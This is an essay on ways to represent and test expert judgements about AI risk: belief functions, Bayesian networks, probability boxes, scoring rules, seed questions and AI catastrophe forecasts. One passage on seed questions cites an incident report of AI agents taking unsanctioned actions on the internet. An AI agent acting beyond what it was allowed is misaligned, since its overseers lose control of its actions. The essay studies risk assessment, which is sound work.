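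Murray and colleagues say Dempster-Shafer theory represents interval-valued beliefs cleanly, but they chose a Bayesian network, partly because calculations with such intervals can be demanding. Some of their simplifications may understate the risk. The experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average attack, so the model probably gives too little weight to rare, very expensive ones. The researchers also set to zero a "leak" term that would represent routes to harm nobody had modelled. This omission corresponds to an incomplete frame in Dempster-Shafer theory, so switching to probabilities doesn't solve the problem of unlisted failures.

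*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for judging when AI has made cyber risk intolerable. It suggests treating an expert's confidence as an *equivalent sample size*, the number of observations the opinion is worth. A 25% estimate worth four observations becomes a Beta(1, 3) distribution, and one worth 400 becomes Beta(100, 300). Field data can then update either distribution. The paper works through a phishing example but doesn't offer a definitive threshold.

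These networks also need many numbers. An event with ten possible yes-or-no causes has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and each may need its own probability. Assuming independence is as much of a problem as it is for Dempster's rule. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues point out that ten parameters form 45 pairs that could be correlated, and that most current models assume independence. They consider this assumption rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others.

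### Does a distribution claim too much?

Lohn replies that distributions have the disadvantage of "enforcing structure that is rarely justified". His two examples are assuming a particular shape of curve and requiring the weights of all theorised outcomes to add up to one. The second seems unfair, because an expert's masses must also add up to one.

The objection to choosing a shape is stronger. Someone who knows nothing about a failure rate might spread the probability evenly from 0 to 1, which gives a mean of 0.5. Someone else might spread it evenly over the orders of magnitude from one in a million to 1, so that a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 is as likely as a rate between 10% and 100%. That gives a mean of 0.07. Both curves seem to express ignorance, but the first makes the expected loss about seven times as large as the second does.

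For common failures, the choice of starting curve soon stops mattering. After 1,000 runs with 50 failures, both curves have a mean of about 5%. But if all 1,000 runs pass, the means are 0.1% and 0.016%, a sixfold difference. The starting curve therefore matters most for failures that nobody has yet seen. An expert who gives the triplet [0, 0, 1] doesn't have to choose a curve, although the company still has to choose a pessimism index before it can act.

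### Keeping every distribution that fits

A compromise is to keep every probability distribution consistent with what the expert knows. For a numerical quantity, a *probability box* can represent this set by giving lower and upper limits on the chance that the quantity falls below each value.

Suppose an expert is 80% sure that an agent's failure rate is between 0.1 and 0.4, and says nothing about the other 20%. A fitted Beta curve has a single shape and mean. A probability box allows any mean from 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. In this case, a belief function with a mass of 0.8 on the expert's range and 0.2 on the whole scale from 0 to 1 gives the same limits.

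Sets of probabilities can also express judgements that belief functions can't. Suppose an expert on the company's AI agent says only that the first serious failure is at least as likely to be a leak as destroyed data. The set contains every distribution that gives a leak at least as much probability as destroyed data. Destroyed data therefore can't have a probability above 1/2, and a belief function can record only this limit, by putting 0.5 on "anything except destroyed data" and 0.5 on the whole frame. That still permits a probability of 0.4 for destroyed data and 0.1 for a leak, which the expert has ruled out. If both failures would do equal damage, and email filters would prevent leaks as cheaply and reliably as backups would prevent data loss, we can conclude from the set, but not from the belief function, that the filters are at least as good a purchase.

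The drawback of this flexibility is that a very cautious set of probabilities may never narrow as evidence arrives. If an expert starts with every possible Beta distribution, the mean could still be almost anything from 0 to 1 after 1,000 runs without a failure, because some of the starting distributions carry as much weight as millions of observed failures. Dempster's rule avoids this problem because combining total ignorance with the first piece of evidence gives the same belief function as that evidence alone.

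### Rewarding an honest answer

So far, these are arguments about what each method can express. An obvious way to choose between them would be to see which gives more accurate answers. For probabilities, analysts have *proper scoring rules*, which give forecasters the best expected score when they state what they really think. The best known is the *Brier score*:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

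Suppose an expert thinks an agent has a 20% chance of failing. If she reports 20%, she expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she reports 10% to sound reassuring, the expected penalty is 0.17, and if she reports 50% to sound cautious, it is 0.25.

Judging a forecaster by this score requires many outcomes. If there is no existential catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics in the 2023 experiment will receive a penalty of 0.000001 for their forecast of 0.10%, and the concerned group 0.0625 for their 25%. That would favour the sceptics but hardly prove them right, because the concerned group also thought catastrophe would probably not happen.

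For intervals, no rule of the usual kind exists. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that a scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities can't have all three of the following properties:

- It is *real-valued*, so the penalty is a single number.
- It is *continuous*, so a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the penalty.
- It is *strictly proper*, so an honest interval is better than any other answer.

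The reason is easiest to see with one yes-or-no event. The rule gives each interval one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't. If two intervals have the same penalty when the event happens, the one with the larger penalty when it doesn't is never the better answer. If both penalties are the same, the rule can't distinguish the intervals. The penalty pairs for all the intervals that someone could have reason to give must therefore lie on a single curve, along which one penalty falls as the other rises. But the two ends of an interval can move separately, so the intervals form a two-dimensional set, and no continuous rule can map that set onto a one-dimensional curve without giving some different intervals the same penalties.

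In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly generalise the theorem and use it to argue that two claims by the philosopher Jim Joyce can't both be right. Joyce holds that degrees of belief are rational because of their accuracy, and also that they may be imprecise. The result also affects triplets, because a belief and a plausibility are a lower and an upper number, whatever the expert means by them.

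Some scoring rules avoid the theorem, but each has a drawback. Seidenfeld and his colleagues offered a rule that uses a further score to break ties, so the penalty is no longer a single number. Other rules take a weighted average of two kinds of error, committing to something false and failing to commit to something true. The amount of imprecision that scores best then depends on the weights, which someone has to choose.

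A more practical idea is to tell experts in advance how the company will use their intervals. It could draw a pessimism index at random, use it to turn each interval into a probability, and score that probability with the Brier score. With an index of 0.3, the interval from 0.1 to 0.4 becomes 0.1 + 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.19. An expert does best by reporting both ends honestly if she accepts the index as a way of settling her own indecision, but she has no such incentive if she rejects it.

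### The interval that is never wrong

Counting failures is a cruder check. If an expert gives each of 100 similar agents a belief in failure of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.4, 25 failures would fit the interval and 60 would not. But an expert who gives every agent a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 passes whatever happens, despite telling the company nothing. Betting doesn't expose this expert either, because someone who buys tickets only at a price of 0 and sells them only at a price of 1 never loses money.

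A useful check must therefore reward narrow intervals as well as correct ones. The company could publish how often an expert's intervals fitted the results and how wide they were, and let readers judge the trade-off.

Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility may prove less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. They may also prove more accurate, if it is easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true. He hopes there will never be enough catastrophes to test this. His main reason for moving away from probability is to describe and communicate risk better, not to improve accuracy. That is reasonable, but it gives policymakers no evidence that belief and plausibility are more trustworthy than probabilities.

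### Testing the experts first

When the real question has no answer yet, an analyst can still test the experts. Roger Cooke's *Classical Method* does this with *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each one, the experts give a best estimate and a range that they are, say, 90% sure contains the true answer. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers. An expert whose ranges contain only nine is overconfident and gets less weight on the real questions. The method also favours narrow ranges, so experts can't score well just by making their ranges very wide. Lorenz and Fritz count this kind of weighting among the standard protocols in high-stakes fields.

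Researchers still dispute whether weighting experts by their performance on seed questions works. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe an exchange between Cooke and two critics, Bolger and Rowe. The critics argue that seed questions mostly test skill at describing uncertainty, so a well-calibrated person who knows little could outrank an overconfident expert who knows a lot. Cooke answers that the weights should reflect calibration, and that he sees no reason it wouldn't carry over to the real questions.

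Seed questions for AI failures would have to concern recent, recorded behaviour. Before AISI published its incident report, for example, an analyst could have asked experts to estimate how many of the 122 runs involved an agent taking unsanctioned actions on the internet. An analyst could also ask how many incidents in a company's latest log involved deleted files.

The same approach could test triplets. An analyst might collect 50 old claims, such as "this agent will lose data within six months", and show an expert the evidence available at the time but not the outcome. If the expert gives each claim a belief of 0.6, at least about 30 should have come true. The analyst would also have to report how much the expert assigned to ignorance, since an expert who always answers [0, 0, 1] can't fail. Nobody seems to have tried this, though it would test Lohn's proposal much better than further argument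 would. It would still be little help in checking judgements about catastrophes, because no seed questions exist for them.

Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only for well-understood, local causes. They also find no evidence that complicated ways of processing experts' answers do better than simple ways of combining them. This lack of evidence counts against both elaborate rules for belief functions and elaborate Bayesian networks.

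### How accurate are forecasters now?

Machines have caught up with the best human forecasters on some questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model reached parity with superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. In September it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. They estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The Institute asked its expert panel a similar question in May and June:

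| AI-caused catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. That spread says little about the real uncertainty, because models tend to share errors.

The parity result may not carry over to these questions. Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk, such as how much a given capability helps an attacker at a given step. They also leave open whether superforecasters can answer such questions well. Rae and Alexander explain why this might be hard. General forecasting skill works best where the past is a good guide, specialist knowledge works best where people understand the causes, and all forms of expertise are weakest where neither condition holds.

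Very small probabilities are also almost impossible to check. AIRO puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%. If the true chance were ten times as high, we would still expect only about one catastrophe in 1,000 years at that rate.

The evidence on AI risk estimates themselves is mostly about consistency. Murray and colleagues report that simulated experts followed much the same trend as one of two groups of human experts, and that their estimates based on two similar benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The researchers also asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch a badly wrong number in a field they know, but only one reviewer took part, and neither his review nor the consistency results show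 that the other numbers are right.

Smaller harms offer a better test. AIRO also forecasts less extreme outcomes, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people can observe smaller losses and might learn something from them about larger ones. A forecaster who is badly wrong about AI-enabled cyberattacks over the next few years would deserve less trust in their forecasts for 2050. But a good record on cyberattacks wouldn't show much about their ability to forecast a catastrophe with different causes. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model similarly, for example by comparing its estimates with trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. Researchers could partially test belief functions in the same ways.

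### Do public probabilities inform or mislead?

In the autumn of 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford doubts that exchanging such figures is a good way to start a serious conversation. Forecasters are usually expected to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but this doesn't help if the event is human extinction. He adds that people often make predictions to attract attention or build a reputation, and that even an accurate number can leave out what matters. For example, a maker of mainframe computers once forecast world demand for computing power without asking whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops.

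Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that when an AI researcher says 20%, the public reasonably assumes the number comes from an established procedure. Most probabilities that people meet in daily life do, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery. Defenders of figures like the researcher's say that a probability only reports the speaker's state of mind. But a client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser had simply guessed a 0.05% chance of ruin, even if the guess was sincere.

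The case for publishing numbers is that the alternatives are worse. Valentine admits that "a small but serious chance" leaves out the estimate, and that refusing to answer conveys almost nothing. Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast using a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast that damage will rise tenfold can be shown to be wrong. Touzet and colleagues want regulators to compare the results of risk models with limits set in advance, which requires numbers of some kind. These arguments are strongest for estimates with a published method and weaker for a figure in a social media post.

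In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) is much more worried about AI than the critics who call probabilities of extinction from AI too unreliable to guide policy, but she sympathises with their demand for scientific standards. She thinks looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI regulation. But she also thinks waiting for proof could be fatal, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. When her colleagues tried to repeat a 2025 trial of AI coding tools with newer ones, the design failed because developers didn't want to risk working without AI. She hopes researchers can agree on enough facts in time to justify serious technical standards.

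Belief and plausibility would answer part of Valentine's complaint. An expert who says "The evidence for this is very weak, but we can't rule it out" tells the public that no established procedure produced the figure. But Valentine warns that careful explanations seldom survive being quoted out of context, and a triplet depends on more context than a probability does. If a scientist gave [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], a headline could easily report that the scientist finds AI catastrophe 99.7% plausible.
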